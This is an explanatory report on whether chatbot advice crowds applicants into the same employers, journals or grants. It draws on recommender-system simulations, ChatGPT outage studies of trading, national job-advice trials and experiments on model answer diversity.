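Job applications can grow in the same way. Suppose graduates who would have sent 1,000 applications send 1,200 after asking a chatbot, and the share going to lesser-known employers falls from 30% to 27%. Those employers receive 324 applications instead of 300. An author with one finished paper can't submit it to an extra journal, so a journal that loses share also loses submissions.

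### When the system learns from its own advice

Lee and Hosanagar's experiment may understate the effect of recommendations when everyone sees them. The retailer's systems learned from purchases across the whole website, most of them made by people who had seen no recommendations. If everyone sees recommendations, the systems increasingly learn from choices they influenced.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with 100 users, a steady supply of new items and six recommender systems. One system recommended items at random, and an ideal one had exact data on what each user would enjoy. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. For example, two users who each chose ten items, five of them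 the same, score 5/15, or 0.33.

When the systems learned from users' choices only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When the systems learned again after every round, all except the random one made users more alike than the ideal system did, without making them better off. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices moved closest to someone else's.

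The critique *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) found that this result depends on which users are compared. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the person the system considered most similar, who could change each time the system learned. When users are paired by their true preferences, which stay the same, not every system makes them too alike. But Chaney and colleagues also compared random pairs of users, and the effect remained for every system except the random one. Random pairs are the better test for crowding because an applicant competes with everyone in the market, not only people with similar tastes.

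But users can make similar choices without concentrating on a few items. If every graduate applied to all 20 openings in a market, their choices would be identical, but each opening would get the same number of applications. Two of the simulated systems made users' choices about equally similar, but one spread those choices more evenly across the items.

All of these results concern systems that learn from purchases or clicks, whereas a chatbot learns mainly from text. A chatbot could still create a feedback loop if people publish lists of good employers that an AI model helped write, and later models learn from those lists or find them in a web search. That loop would probably run more slowly than a shop's, because a new list has to appear online before it can affect anyone else's advice. In all of these studies, the popular item also never ran out, so its popularity gave nobody a reason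 to avoid it.

### What traders did when ChatGPT went down

Trading records can show how people behave with and without a chatbot, because they are precise to the second and chatbots sometimes fail without warning. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 complete ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks, it compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

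Small investors traded 5.6% less during the outages. Outage days may have been unusual in other ways, but the drop remained when He left out days with company news or major economic announcements. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University that also found a significant fall in trading during ChatGPT outages. The fall in that research was largest for companies with recent news, according to the literature review in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026).

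People evidently use ChatGPT when they decide whether to trade. It is harder to establish whether it makes them trade alike. The strongest evidence in a paper by He is that stocks moved together less when ChatGPT was down. A single common factor could explain 17.0% of price movements across the market normally, but 11.4% during outages. He concludes that ChatGPT brings investors' beliefs closer together.

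Some of He's other results are less convincing. He infers disagreement among investors from unusually heavy trading in a stock, an indirect measure, particularly when small investors are trading less. If ChatGPT led people to buy or sell the same stocks, the gap between small investors' purchases and sales should have shrunk during outages, but it did not change significantly. The gap did fluctuate more, which He takes as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates trades. The one-third fall in the common factor also seems large next to a 5.6% fall in small investors' trading, although the investors who kept trading also lacked ChatGPT. He could not see what anyone asked, what ChatGPT answered or which accounts then traded.

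The *ESG Beliefs* review describes another change that looks more like people following a common signal. Before ChatGPT, the trades of short sellers, who bet on prices falling, tracked an AI-based measure of sentiment, while those of small investors did not. Afterwards, small investors' trades tracked it more closely and short sellers' trades less closely. So some people may stop using a signal once it becomes common, though the short sellers may have had other reasons.

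Ballestero and colleagues cite Cao, Wang and Yang's *When AI Fails* (2026) as field evidence of monoculture in cryptocurrency. The paper uses a natural experiment, in which an event outside traders' control changes their access to AI. If its conclusion holds, the agreement that audits find in models' answers also appears in how people trade with their own money. But the result can't be applied directly to applicants, who have no warning sign like the rising price that traders see.

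Another study of cryptocurrency shows why outages reveal only part of people's reliance on AI. *AIDA* (2026), which presents a registry of AI outages, found that fewer new trading programs appeared when AI services were down, while programs already in use carried on trading. Job seekers may resemble those programs. A graduate who asked for a list of employers in September can go on applying to them through an outage in October, so a study of that outage would find no effect even if the whole list had come from a chatbot. (*AIDA* measured reliance on AI, and did not test whether the programs made similar trades.)

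Researchers have also studied whether AI models herd when they trade themselves. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that models in Federal Reserve experiments copied others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models repeated analysts' ratings they were shown. Nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in live markets. Even a model that never copies anyone can give the same answer to every applicant who asks, so the difference matters less for applicants than it might seem.

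### The spread of a project name

People's use of a model's suggestion is visible on GitHub, where the number of projects called Ledgerly rose from 10 to 803 in 2026. In the experiment discussed earlier, Schipper asked nine models, five times each, for ten names for an invoicing service aimed at freelancers. The 450 suggestions included 174 different names, but all nine models suggested Ledgerly at least once.

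Schipper traces such names to the nouns in the request. The model goes from "invoices" to "ledger", for example, and adds an ending that sounds like a product, so people who word their requests differently can end up with the same name. More specific requests also tended to produce fewer different names. The lists for a program that watches log files contained 128 names, and 31 of the 45 lists included Spikewatch. The lists for the heroine of a fantasy novel contained 317, though 35 of the 45 included an Isolde. Adding detail to a question can therefore lead more people to the same answer if the detail describes a need that thousands of users share, rather than something personal such as a home town.

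Several things other than advice could have contributed to the rise of Ledgerly:

- AI tools have made software much easier to write, so there may simply be more invoicing projects of every name.
- People can think of "ledger" without help, and many companies already have names ending in "-ly".
- A course or tutorial that used the name for its example could have produced hundreds of copies.
- A coding program may have created and named projects on its own, in which case nobody decided to follow anything.

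Growth in the number of projects probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Even if ten times as many people had started invoicing projects, the name would still have become eight times as common among them. Copies and automatic naming are harder to rule out from a count alone. One could check how many of the 803 projects share code, and whether equally obvious names that the models seldom suggest have grown as fast. There is better evidence of cause for Glyphfall, a smaller case in which developers confirmed where the name came from. GitHub had no project called Glyphfall before 2026 and fifteen by November.

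The count also can't be turned into a follow rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the suggestion and rejected it. If 8,000 people were offered Ledgerly, about one in ten used it, but the rate would be about one in a thousand if 800,000 were offered it.

### How often people act on what they are told

For older recommender systems, Lee and Hosanagar cite estimates from 2008 that 60% of media choices on Netflix and nearly 35% of sales at Amazon originated from recommendations. These figures measure the share of choices that began with a recommendation, which can be high even when people accept few of the recommendations they see. Someone who sees 40 suggested films every evening, and watches one of them on six evenings out of ten, has accepted 6 suggestions out of 400, or 1.5%. Crowding depends mainly on how many people choose from the suggested list and how much the lists overlap.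 Fleder and Hosanagar cite a 2004 experiment by Senecal and Nantel in which online recommendations influenced people's choices, sometimes more than recommendations from other people did.

Surveys about chatbots mostly count people who asked for advice, whether or not they followed it. In industry surveys, more than 40% of small investors used generative AI for investment decisions. The 26% of students mentioned earlier who had used AI in their college search include any who disregarded the answer. The finding that about a quarter of Gen Z had followed career advice from ChatGPT is closer to a follow rate, but it counts anyone who had ever followed such advice, and the total includes people who never asked for any.

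Follow rates probably also vary greatly with the stakes. A tourist who tries a recommended restaurant risks one evening, and a shopper can often return a purchase, but a student who takes advice on a degree commits several years. If higher stakes make people more hesitant, applicants will follow advice about jobs more readily than advice about grant calls.

Even if measured accurately, the share of people who follow the advice would overstate its effect, because some would have made the same choice without it. If 30% of advised graduates apply to the recommended bank, and 20% of similar graduates apply without asking, the advice has changed the decision of only ten out of every hundred advised. Nearly all the apparent followers might have applied anyway if the employer is famous. But almost every follower is an extra applicant for an obscure employer, so a popular model could overwhelm a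 small firm by recommending it, even if few people follow the advice.

Researchers measuring this for chatbots would need to know what a model recommended to each person, where that person then applied, and where comparable people applied without the advice. None of the evidence from shops, markets or GitHub links a recommendation to an application, and the application totals described earlier aren't enough to establish whether applicants' choices have changed. Usually no single company can see both, because the AI company has the recommendation and the employer has the application. A job site that people can search from inside a chatbot, such as Indeed, is better placed to connect the two. Trials of job advice, which the next section covers, do follow people from a recommendation to an application, but mostly with advice from older systems.

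## Do the gains from better targeting survive when many are advised?

Public employment services in Denmark, France and Sweden have tested recommendations on job seekers and tracked whether they found work. None of them used a chatbot, but their trials address whether advice that helps a few people find work still helps when most of their competitors get it too. Data from shops and stock markets can't answer that question.

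### How an ordinary trial misses crowding

An ordinary trial gives advice to some people, chosen at random, and compares them with a control group that gets none. This works well for most drugs, because one patient's recovery doesn't make another patient sicker. But job seekers compete for the same jobs, so advising one group can also change the control group's results.

Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 60 jobs, all of which will fill. Without advice, everyone has a 60% chance of a job. Researchers then advise 50 people, who get 35 of the jobs and leave 25 for the other 50. In this trial, 70% of the advised group got jobs, against 50% of the control group. Only half of that 20-point gap is a gain for the advised group; the rest is a loss to the control group, and the town has no more people in work than before. If everyone got the advice, each person's chance would go back to 60%.

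A trial can also make advice look worse than it is. If advised people compete for the same few jobs, a trial that advises most of the town will show little benefit, even though the same advice might have helped a small number of people a great deal.

To tell these cases apart, researchers can randomise twice. They first randomly assign towns to have nobody, some people or most people advised, then randomly choose who gets advice within each town. If unadvised people do worse in towns where more of their neighbours get advice, advised people are taking jobs from them. If advised people do worse where more others share the advice, they are crowding one another out.

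### Denmark: gains that disappear

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, used this method on all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment insurance benefits in Denmark on 17 March 2019. These people had to log in to the national job site at least once a week. A panel on their home page showed some of them the number of current vacancies within 50 km in the occupations they had listed, suggestions of up to three other occupations, or both.

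The suggestions came from records of which occupations unemployed people had moved into between 2013 and 2016. For each starting occupation, the researchers kept the five most common moves. They left out occupations that had no vacancies or required different qualifications, but they didn't limit how many people could get the same suggestion. Two unemployed cooks would therefore get suggestions from much the same list of five occupations.

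Nobody got advice in ten municipalities, 60% of job seekers got it in another 44, and 90% got it in the remaining 44. Because people look for work across municipal borders, the researchers measured the share advised in each municipality and its neighbours combined. The table shows how much more, in Danish kroner, advised people earned over the following year than unadvised people in areas where a similar share got advice. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

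| Share of local job seekers advised | Shown other occupations | Shown vacancy numbers | Shown both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +12,700 | +12,400 | +11,400 |
| 50% to 75% | +1,200 | +3,000 | +100 |
| Over 75% | −2,000 | −700 | −900 |

In areas where no more than half of job seekers got advice, either vacancy numbers or suggested occupations alone raised earnings by almost 9%. Where more than three-quarters got advice, advised people earned about the same as everyone else. An ordinary trial would have missed both results. When Altmann and colleagues ignored the differences between areas, they found a gain of 1.9% from vacancy numbers and no clear gain from suggested occupations after a year.

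Unadvised people did not lose out where more of their neighbours got advice. They earned slightly more, although this could be chance. This resembles the earlier example of 100 openings, in which people who ignored the AI model had better odds once its followers had crowded into the favourites.

The researchers also fitted a straight line to the results. For suggested occupations, it implies that an advised person gains about 18,400 kroner when almost nobody else gets advice. That gain shrinks by about 1,800 kroner for every ten percentage points added to the share advised, and is about 100 kroner when everyone is advised. The average benefit across all job seekers, advised or not, is largest when about half get advice. It is then roughly 4,600 kroner if unadvised people are unaffected, or 6,600 if their apparent gain is real. In an August 2023 presentation, Altmann and colleagues concluded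 that it did not seem possible to improve everyone's prospects by advising everyone, so policymakers would have to decide whom to advise. One option is to advise people whose usual occupations have few vacancies. In areas where few people got advice, suggesting other occupations raised these people's working hours about four times as much as it did for people in occupations with more vacancies.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence, and outcomes for people who had been unemployed a year earlier did not differ significantly between the same areas. The size of the gain is less certain, because the large gains come from people living next to the ten municipalities where nobody got advice. An area could fall below 50% only if it included one of those ten. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, an IZA World of Labor summary by the same researchers, puts the gain at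 "more than 5%".

It is also unclear how the advice had such a large effect. During the first four weeks, the share of applications going to suggested occupations rose only from 26.5% to 27.1%. Job seekers had to register about two applications a week to keep their benefits and may not have registered the rest, so the true change could be bigger. Still, a shift as small as the recorded one would not normally raise earnings by 9%.

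The direct evidence of crowding is also weaker than the evidence on earnings. Altmann and colleagues could not count applications to each vacancy, so they compared total applications with total vacancies in each occupation. People who were shown other occupations faced about 13% more applications per vacancy in the most heavily advised areas than in the least, but this difference could be due to chance and disappeared over the full year. The trial therefore shows fairly convincingly that the benefit shrinks as more people get the advice. Competition for the same vacancies is the most likely reason, but the trial does not confirm it.

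### Sweden: little crowding, but few extra applications

*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) tested a system that recommends particular vacancies instead of occupations. The test ran from April 2021 to March 2022 on Platsbanken, Sweden's largest job board, and covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The system was a collaborative filter, like the shopping panels described earlier. It used the past 30 days of clicks to recommend up to ten vacancies that had interested people with similar tastes.

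The researchers excluded vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the past month, about 15% of all vacancies, to keep the filter from sending too many users to the same popular ones. They did not otherwise coordinate what different users saw.

They randomised both sides of the market to test for crowding. Half the users saw recommendations, and only half the vacancies could appear in them. Users who saw no recommendations had no reason to treat the two sets of vacancies differently, and they applied to both at the same rate. They were only 1.5% less likely to get the jobs that could be recommended, probably because of extra competition from users who saw the recommendations.

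People who saw recommendations sent 31% more applications to recommended vacancies and slightly fewer elsewhere, so their total did not clearly change. Their employment rate over the following months rose by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%, a relative gain of 0.7%. A later summary, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, gives the relative gain as 0.6% and again reports limited congestion.

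However, the recommendations led to very few extra applications. Without a recommendation, users applied to about 0.7% of the vacancies on their lists. A 31% increase raises that to about 0.9%, or two extra applications for every thousand recommendations. Promoted vacancies received only 2% more applications in total, too few to crowd them much even if everyone had been sent to the same kind of job.

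Le Barbanchon and colleagues also calculate that congestion reduced a 2% gain in hires at potentially recommended jobs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That figure understates the harm because it comes from comparing users who saw recommendations with users who did not. When a promoted vacancy becomes harder to get for both groups, most of the loss cancels out of the comparison.

It is therefore uncertain whether Sweden gained any jobs overall. A project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, concludes that the system created extra matches. But firms with more promoted vacancies did not hire significantly more people. The researchers point out that 2% more applications would be unlikely to change hiring visibly, so the test may have been too weak. They also kept some local markets free of recommendations for the last five months and found no significant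 difference in clicks, applications or firm size. That comparison did not cover how many job seekers found work in each market.

### France: choosing recommendations for the whole market

The French experiment did the most to plan for crowding. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) worked with La Bonne Boîte, a public website that uses records of past hiring to predict which firms will soon need staff, whether or not they have advertised. In November 2019 the researchers began emailing about two-thirds of a group of 800,000 job seekers. They suggested one or two firms that each person might try, drawn from about 40,000 establishments.

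The researchers used a lottery to choose which firms to name to each job seeker, since naming the firm most likely to hire each person would have sent similar people to the same firms. They calculated the lottery's probabilities to produce the most hires in total. Their model assumed that a firm reads a smaller share of its applications as they pile up relative to the number of people it expects to hire. It also allowed for people being less likely to apply, and to be hired, outside their own occupation.

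Suppose one firm expects to hire 20 people and another expects to hire ten. If 30 identical job seekers ask for advice, a system that always recommends the firm hiring more people would send them all to the first. In a simple version of the French model, the best plan sends about 20 to the first firm and ten to the second, so each job seeker has a two in three chance of being sent to the first.

The job seekers received three emails. *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market* (2024), a later presentation of the results, reports that 64% opened an email and 25% clicked on a link. In a follow-up survey, the application rate to recommended firms was 7.3%. The researchers estimate that it would have been about 6.3% without the recommendation, so most of those who seemed to follow the advice would have applied anyway.

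The share who found a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points from 15.4%, a relative increase of about 1%. That is around 750 people among the 534,000 in the emailed group, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The share who found any job did not clearly change. The evidence that the emails redirected people is stronger, because a recommendation made a job seeker 18% more likely to be hired by the recommended firm.

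Behaghel and colleagues also found that applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the website (about one in 150 led to a job, compared with one in 390). But job seekers don't normally pick firms at random. Judging by the number of applications they sent and how many found work, about one in 210 of their applications succeeded, so applications to recommended firms were only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as those people were already sending.

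To test for crowding, the researchers recommended some firms to an average of 42 people and others to 84. Applications to the second group of firms were 13% less likely to succeed, which is consistent with crowding, but again the difference could be due to chance. It also seems too large for crowding to explain, because if a recommendation raises the application rate by one percentage point, 42 more recommendations bring a firm less than half an extra application on average.

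An earlier version of the study, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* (2022), estimated that the emails had increased job finding overall, because they moved people out of occupations with too many applicants. The abstract of the 2024 version no longer includes this claim. The French trial therefore shows that good hiring data can identify better places to apply, and it offers a workable way to spread people among them, but it doesn't establish that doing so puts more people in work.

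### Recommending workers to employers

Employers can crowd too, if a recommender sends many of them to the same few workers. Horton (2012) studied worker recommendations in *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking*, using oDesk, a website where businesses hired freelancers for remote work. From June 2011, some new employers saw about six recommended workers right after posting a job and could invite them to apply, while others saw no recommendations.

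The recommendations raised the fill rate for technical jobs, such as programming, by nearly 17%. They made no difference for non-technical jobs, where employers already had more applicants and probably found them easier to screen. Employers with technical jobs also hired more people who had applied without an invitation. Horton suggests that having good candidates available made employers look through all their applications more carefully.

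The algorithm partly allowed for crowding by favouring workers who seemed to be free, for instance because they had just finished a project. But Horton's evidence against crowding is mostly about whether recommended workers displaced other applicants for the same job. The experiment did not vary the share of employers who got recommendations, so it can't show whether employers would start competing for the same programmers if they all got recommendations. oDesk later extended the feature to all employers.

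### A job worth having and a real chance of getting it

The systems described so far chose jobs in different ways. The French one, for example, used the chance of being hired, and the Swedish one used what similar users had clicked on. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* argues that a good recommendation has to combine how much a person would like the job with how likely they are to get it.

In a simplified version of the model, the value of seeing a vacancy is the chance of being hired multiplied by the gain from having the job, minus the cost of applying. In an example with three vacancies, the gain is measured in days' pay and each application costs one day's pay.

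| Vacancy | Gain if hired | Chance of being hired | Value of applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous firm | 100 | 2% | 1 |
| Regional insurer | 40 | 10% | 3 |
| Temporary post | 10 | 30% | 2 |

A system that ranks by what people want recommends the famous firm, and one that ranks by their chances recommends the temporary post. The insurer is the best recommendation. (The full model also includes the pain of rejection and the random part of people's tastes.)

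The researchers ran two field experiments with the French employment service. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined the two factors than to those based on either alone. The second tested new systems built on this idea, and they attracted substantially more clicks and applications than the original systems. A system trained to predict applications did almost as well as one designed to approximate the ideal ranking.

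These experiments compared ways of ranking jobs and were not meant to measure what happens when a whole country uses one of them. But the right ranking depends on how many people see it. If enough job seekers follow the advice to apply to the insurer, each one's chance of getting the job might fall from 10% to 4%. The value of applying would then drop from 3 to 0.6, making the insurer the worst of the three choices. The system doesn't correct for this because it ranks vacancies separately for each person.

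### Why the results differ

The experiments don't contradict one another as much as they seem to, because they differ in how widely and how strongly they steered people.

| Experiment | What the system recommended | Allowance for crowding | Effect on applications | Evidence of crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Occupations | Left out those with no vacancies | Share to suggested occupations up from 26.5% to 27.1% | Benefit gone where over 75% got advice |
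| Sweden | Vacancies | Left out the most-clicked 15% | Up from about 7 to 9 per 1,000 recommendations | Promoted jobs 1.5% harder to get |
| France | Firms | Spread recommendations to maximise total hires | Up from about 63 to 73 per 1,000 recommendations | Success 13% lower with twice the recommendations, but uncertain |
| oDesk | Workers, to employers | Favoured workers who seemed free | More invitations from employers | Uninvited applicants lost nothing |
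| *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* | Vacancies | None across users | More than with earlier systems | Not tested |

Le Barbanchon and colleagues think that crowding was lower in Sweden than in Denmark because the Swedish recommendations were more personal. This is plausible, since two people looking for work in the same occupation could get different vacancies in Sweden but would get much the same occupations in Denmark. But only half of Platsbanken's users saw recommendations, so the Swedish trial never reached the share at which the Danish gains disappeared. To test whether personal recommendations prevent crowding, researchers would have to show them to nearly everyone in some markets and to few people in others.

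Other trials suggest that broader search isn't always better. Altmann and colleagues cite a French study that found no effect on employment from encouraging people to use a private advice site, and a separate study that found requiring people to search more broadly might even reduce job finding. In *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (2025), a field experiment with unemployed people in occupations with few vacancies, the vast majority of those who got a message suggesting alternatives opened it. But the French emails showed that far fewer people send an application than open a message.

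All these trials are also too short to capture how employers change their behaviour. In Bagga and Mann's (2026) model, firms become choosier and leave vacancies open for longer when technology makes it easier for workers and firms to make contact. They find that AI has sped up this trend. If they are right, some of the benefit of better recommendations could disappear even if applicants spread out perfectly.

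### What carries over to a chatbot

None of these experiments used a language model to advise job seekers. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) tested one with employers on an online labour market, offering some of them an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not rise. Many of the additional posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-written posts were vaguer, so job seekers wasted time on them. This problem is different from herding, but here too a tool saved its users time without improving the market's results.

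For a general chatbot, the benefits found in these trials are less likely to carry over than the crowding. The French recommendations worked because the researchers had detailed records of which firms were about to hire. Applications to firms with above-median predicted hiring were 3.4 times as likely to succeed as applications to the rest. A chatbot that relies on what people have written about employers has much better information about which firms are well known than about which are recruiting this month. Web search or a link to a job board can tell it which vacancies are open. But it still can't see how many of its other users have applied, so it can't make the kind of allocation the French researchers made. (A job board could show applicants how many others have applied, which the next section considers.)

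The Danish suggestions are the closest match to a chatbot's advice, because people with similar profiles got similar answers and nothing limited how many could get the same one. A chatbot could crowd people more than the Danish system did, because it often names a particular firm with a few places instead of a whole occupation. People who ask for advice are probably also more likely to follow it than people who see a panel on a website they have to visit. But users can give a chatbot much more information about themselves than the Danish system had, which should make its answers more varied, at least for people with unusual circumstances.

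The 75% threshold can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot, because it comes from one country and one kind of advice. Advice would stop helping at a lower share if more of those advised followed it or if it named fewer openings. The threshold also refers to the share of competitors who get advice from the same system, which can be very different from the share of the population who use it. A chatbot might advise only a tenth of all job seekers but most of the new graduates applying to banks.

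### Journals, grants and contests

The experiments all concern labour markets, where some jobs stay empty while suitable people are looking for them. Part of the benefit depends on this, because sending a job seeker to a firm that is short of staff can create a match that would not otherwise have happened. Most grant calls don't have such unfilled places. Better advice can't increase the number of ERC Starting Grants, for example, so if an AI model helps one researcher win one, another researcher loses out.

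Advice could still help in these markets by directing proposals to smaller funds that have trouble finding strong applicants, or entries to contests that few people know about. It could also persuade people with almost no chance of success not to apply, which would save them weeks of writing. In journal publishing, the main gain would be time, because an author who submits first to a journal likely to accept the paper avoids months of waiting, and referees have one less paper to read.

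But mistakes would hurt authors and grant applicants more than job seekers. The French job seekers sent about 40 applications each in four months, so one sent to a crowded firm hardly mattered. Authors can't spread their risk that way. The Danish job seekers could also redirect their search within weeks, whereas a grant applicant may have to wait a year for the next call.

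## Does crowding correct itself?

An applicant who learns that an opening is crowded has good reason to try another. If enough people do this, the crowd around a chatbot's favourites should shrink without anyone managing the market. Job seekers do switch when they can see how many others have applied. But they usually can't see that number, and the correction can overshoot if everyone responds in the same way.

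### A crowded opening is a worse bet

In the earlier example of 100 applicants and 100 openings, applicants who knew their prospects would undo nearly all of the loss from crowding. When half the applicants followed an AI model to its ten better jobs, each could expect only about half as much as someone who avoided those jobs. Followers who knew this would leave until only about 22 remained, at which point both choices would be worth about 0.70 of an ordinary job. The jobs people got would then be worth 69.9 ordinary jobs in total, compared with 57.5 when 50 people follow the advice and 71.0 when nobody does.

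In the economic theory of directed search, applicants weigh what a job offers against the competition they expect for it. A better job therefore attracts more applicants until the lower odds of getting it cancel out its advantage. If one job is worth twice as much as another, an application to it should be half as likely to succeed.

Field evidence suggests that job seekers think this way. In *How Wage Announcements Affect Job Search*, Belot, Kircher and Muller randomly assigned wages to pairs of otherwise similar vacancies. The better-paid vacancies attracted more interest, but some people who saw both showed interest only in the worse-paid one. That makes sense if they expected less competition for it.

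Applicants can see the wage in a job advertisement, though, and they have no similar sign that a chatbot has just suggested a little-known insurer to ten thousand people.

### Rules that fail when everyone uses them

Even people who know about past crowds can have trouble avoiding the next one. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this difficulty in 1994 with a problem named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if no more than about 60 turn up. They know only the attendance in previous weeks. Any prediction they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

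Arthur simulated the problem with agents that used different forecasting rules and dropped those that worked badly. Attendance soon averaged about 60, although it kept fluctuating. The crowd corrected itself only because the agents made different forecasts.

The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game in 1997. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Groups with varied strategies can do well at it. But Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), summarizing this research in *Crowded at the Frontier*, note that players with too little information can coordinate even worse than if they chose at random.

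The same thing could happen to applicants. Suppose two equally good employers have 50 places each, and 70 graduates plan to apply to the first and 30 to the second. If 20 of the 70 switched, every graduate would get a place. But if a chatbot warns all 70 that the first employer is crowded, and they all switch, the second employer gets 100 applications and the first gets none. The warning was true, and it would have helped any one of the 70 who switched alone.

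Experiments on repeated games give limited support for the idea that people learn to avoid crowds after a bad season. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites work by Chmura and Pitz in which people's choices swung back and forth, often to extremes, and rarely settled down. Graduates also get far less practice than players in a game. Most look for a first job only once, so each year's applicants start with no experience of the previous year's crowd. A chatbot advises every cohort, but it normally receives no information about who was rejected.

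### What job seekers do when they can see the competition

The best evidence on real applicants comes from three experiments that Facebook ran on its job board between March and August 2019, covering about 29 million users. The jobs were mostly full-time and didn't require a degree. *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021) analyses the results.

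Users in the control group could see how old a vacancy was but not how many people had applied. Other users, chosen at random, also saw a message on vacancies with fewer than five applications, inviting them to be one of the first to apply. In some versions, more popular vacancies showed the number of applications as a range, such as 21 to 50.

Applicants had good reason to care about this. Among people applying for the same job, those who came late in the queue were more than 65% less likely to get an interview than the first to apply. (Some of that gap may exist because better applicants apply sooner.)

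The messages increased applications to vacancies with fewer than five applicants by an average of 3.8%, with increases ranging from 0.9% to 6.4% across the individual experiments. Applications to vacancies that already had 51 to 200 applicants fell by just under 1%. Job seekers therefore treated a high number of applicants as a warning, unlike the Music Lab listeners, who were more likely to choose a song that many others had downloaded.

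A vacancy's age also affected applications. In the first experiment, Facebook hid it from some users, who then clicked on 3% fewer vacancies and sent 1.8% fewer applications. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search*, an early summary of the same experiments, reports a larger fall, of 4.8%, for vacancies with few or no applicants. Users had evidently been treating a new posting as a sign of few applicants. But they couldn't tell from its age that an old posting had gone unnoticed, and the messages about competition mainly increased applications to older vacancies.

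These changes show which way people move, but they are small. In the published version of the study, *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) conclude that job seekers would rather avoid competition than treat popularity as a sign of quality. Users sent about 332 applications per thousand people. The messages added 2.3 per thousand to the emptiest vacancies and removed 0.7 from those with 51 to 200, according to tables published with the paper. If a chatbot had sent hundreds of extra people to a vacancy, a correction of that size would barely reduce the crowd.

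It's also unclear whether the messages helped people find work. Employers looked at slightly more of the applications from people who saw the messages, but Bhole and colleagues found no detectable change in how many applications led to contact or an interview. Because Facebook showed the messages to only some of its users, we can't tell from the experiments what happens when everyone goes for the jobs with the fewest applicants.

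To find out why people avoided crowds, the researchers asked 1,189 people to choose between invented employers with different wages and numbers of applicants. People strongly preferred employers with fewer applicants. About half also saw an AI system's estimate of their chance of an offer, which reduced the effect of the applicant numbers by a little over 40%. Much of the dislike of crowds therefore seems to come from the lower chance of an offer.

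In a theoretical model by Fradkin and colleagues, a large number of applicants can attract more if the earlier ones had good information about the job. A famous employer's graduate scheme with 5,000 applicants may look prestigious instead of hopeless. Most of the jobs on Facebook didn't have that kind of reputation.

It also matters when people see the number of applicants. In an experiment with 2.3 million LinkedIn users, Gee (*The More You Know*, 2016) found that showing the number made people 3.5% more likely to finish an application, whatever the number was. Bhole and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn users saw it too late, after opening a posting, whereas Facebook users could compare several jobs at once. If they are right, a chatbot that recommends one employer and then mentions the competition may do little to spread applicants out.

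### Models that try to give different answers

Most applicants can't see how many others are applying to the same place, so it would help if AI models avoided sending too many people there. Researchers have tested whether models can avoid crowding into the same choice, but only in games where each model plays for itself. A model that advises applicants has a different task, because people may ignore its recommendations and nobody scores it on what its other users do.

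Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name something on each of 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a car manufacturer. In the first condition, any valid answer would do. In the second, players won a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and in the third, for giving a different one. People could earn a dollar, while the models received only the instructions. The table shows the agreement rates.

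| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Rewarded for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of the same model agreed less than half as often when the game rewarded them for differing, but they still agreed far more often than people did. The models' average agreement rate was 27%, which is what 3.7 equally popular answers would produce. The rate for people was 4%, which corresponds to 25 equally popular answers. The rate also varied widely between models in this condition. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time.

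The models' written reasoning mostly reflected the task and was full of plans to pick something obscure. But two copies can still pick the same answer if they treat the same things as obscure. The models could also produce alternatives. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to write out up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time.

For careers advice, the 58% in the first row is probably a better guide than the 27%. A graduate who asks where to apply doesn't mention that thousands of others are asking the same question, so nothing in the question prompts the model to give an unusual answer. But graduates also tell a chatbot about themselves, which could make its answers more varied than in this game, where all the players got identical questions.

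Ballestero and colleagues collected their main results in November 2025, and newer models may be better at avoiding crowding. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, in games where each model knew it was playing with copies of itself. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own), 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst.

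Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller models did well when they had to match their copy's choice but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently. So copies of the same model can make different choices when they need to, though not all models manage it.

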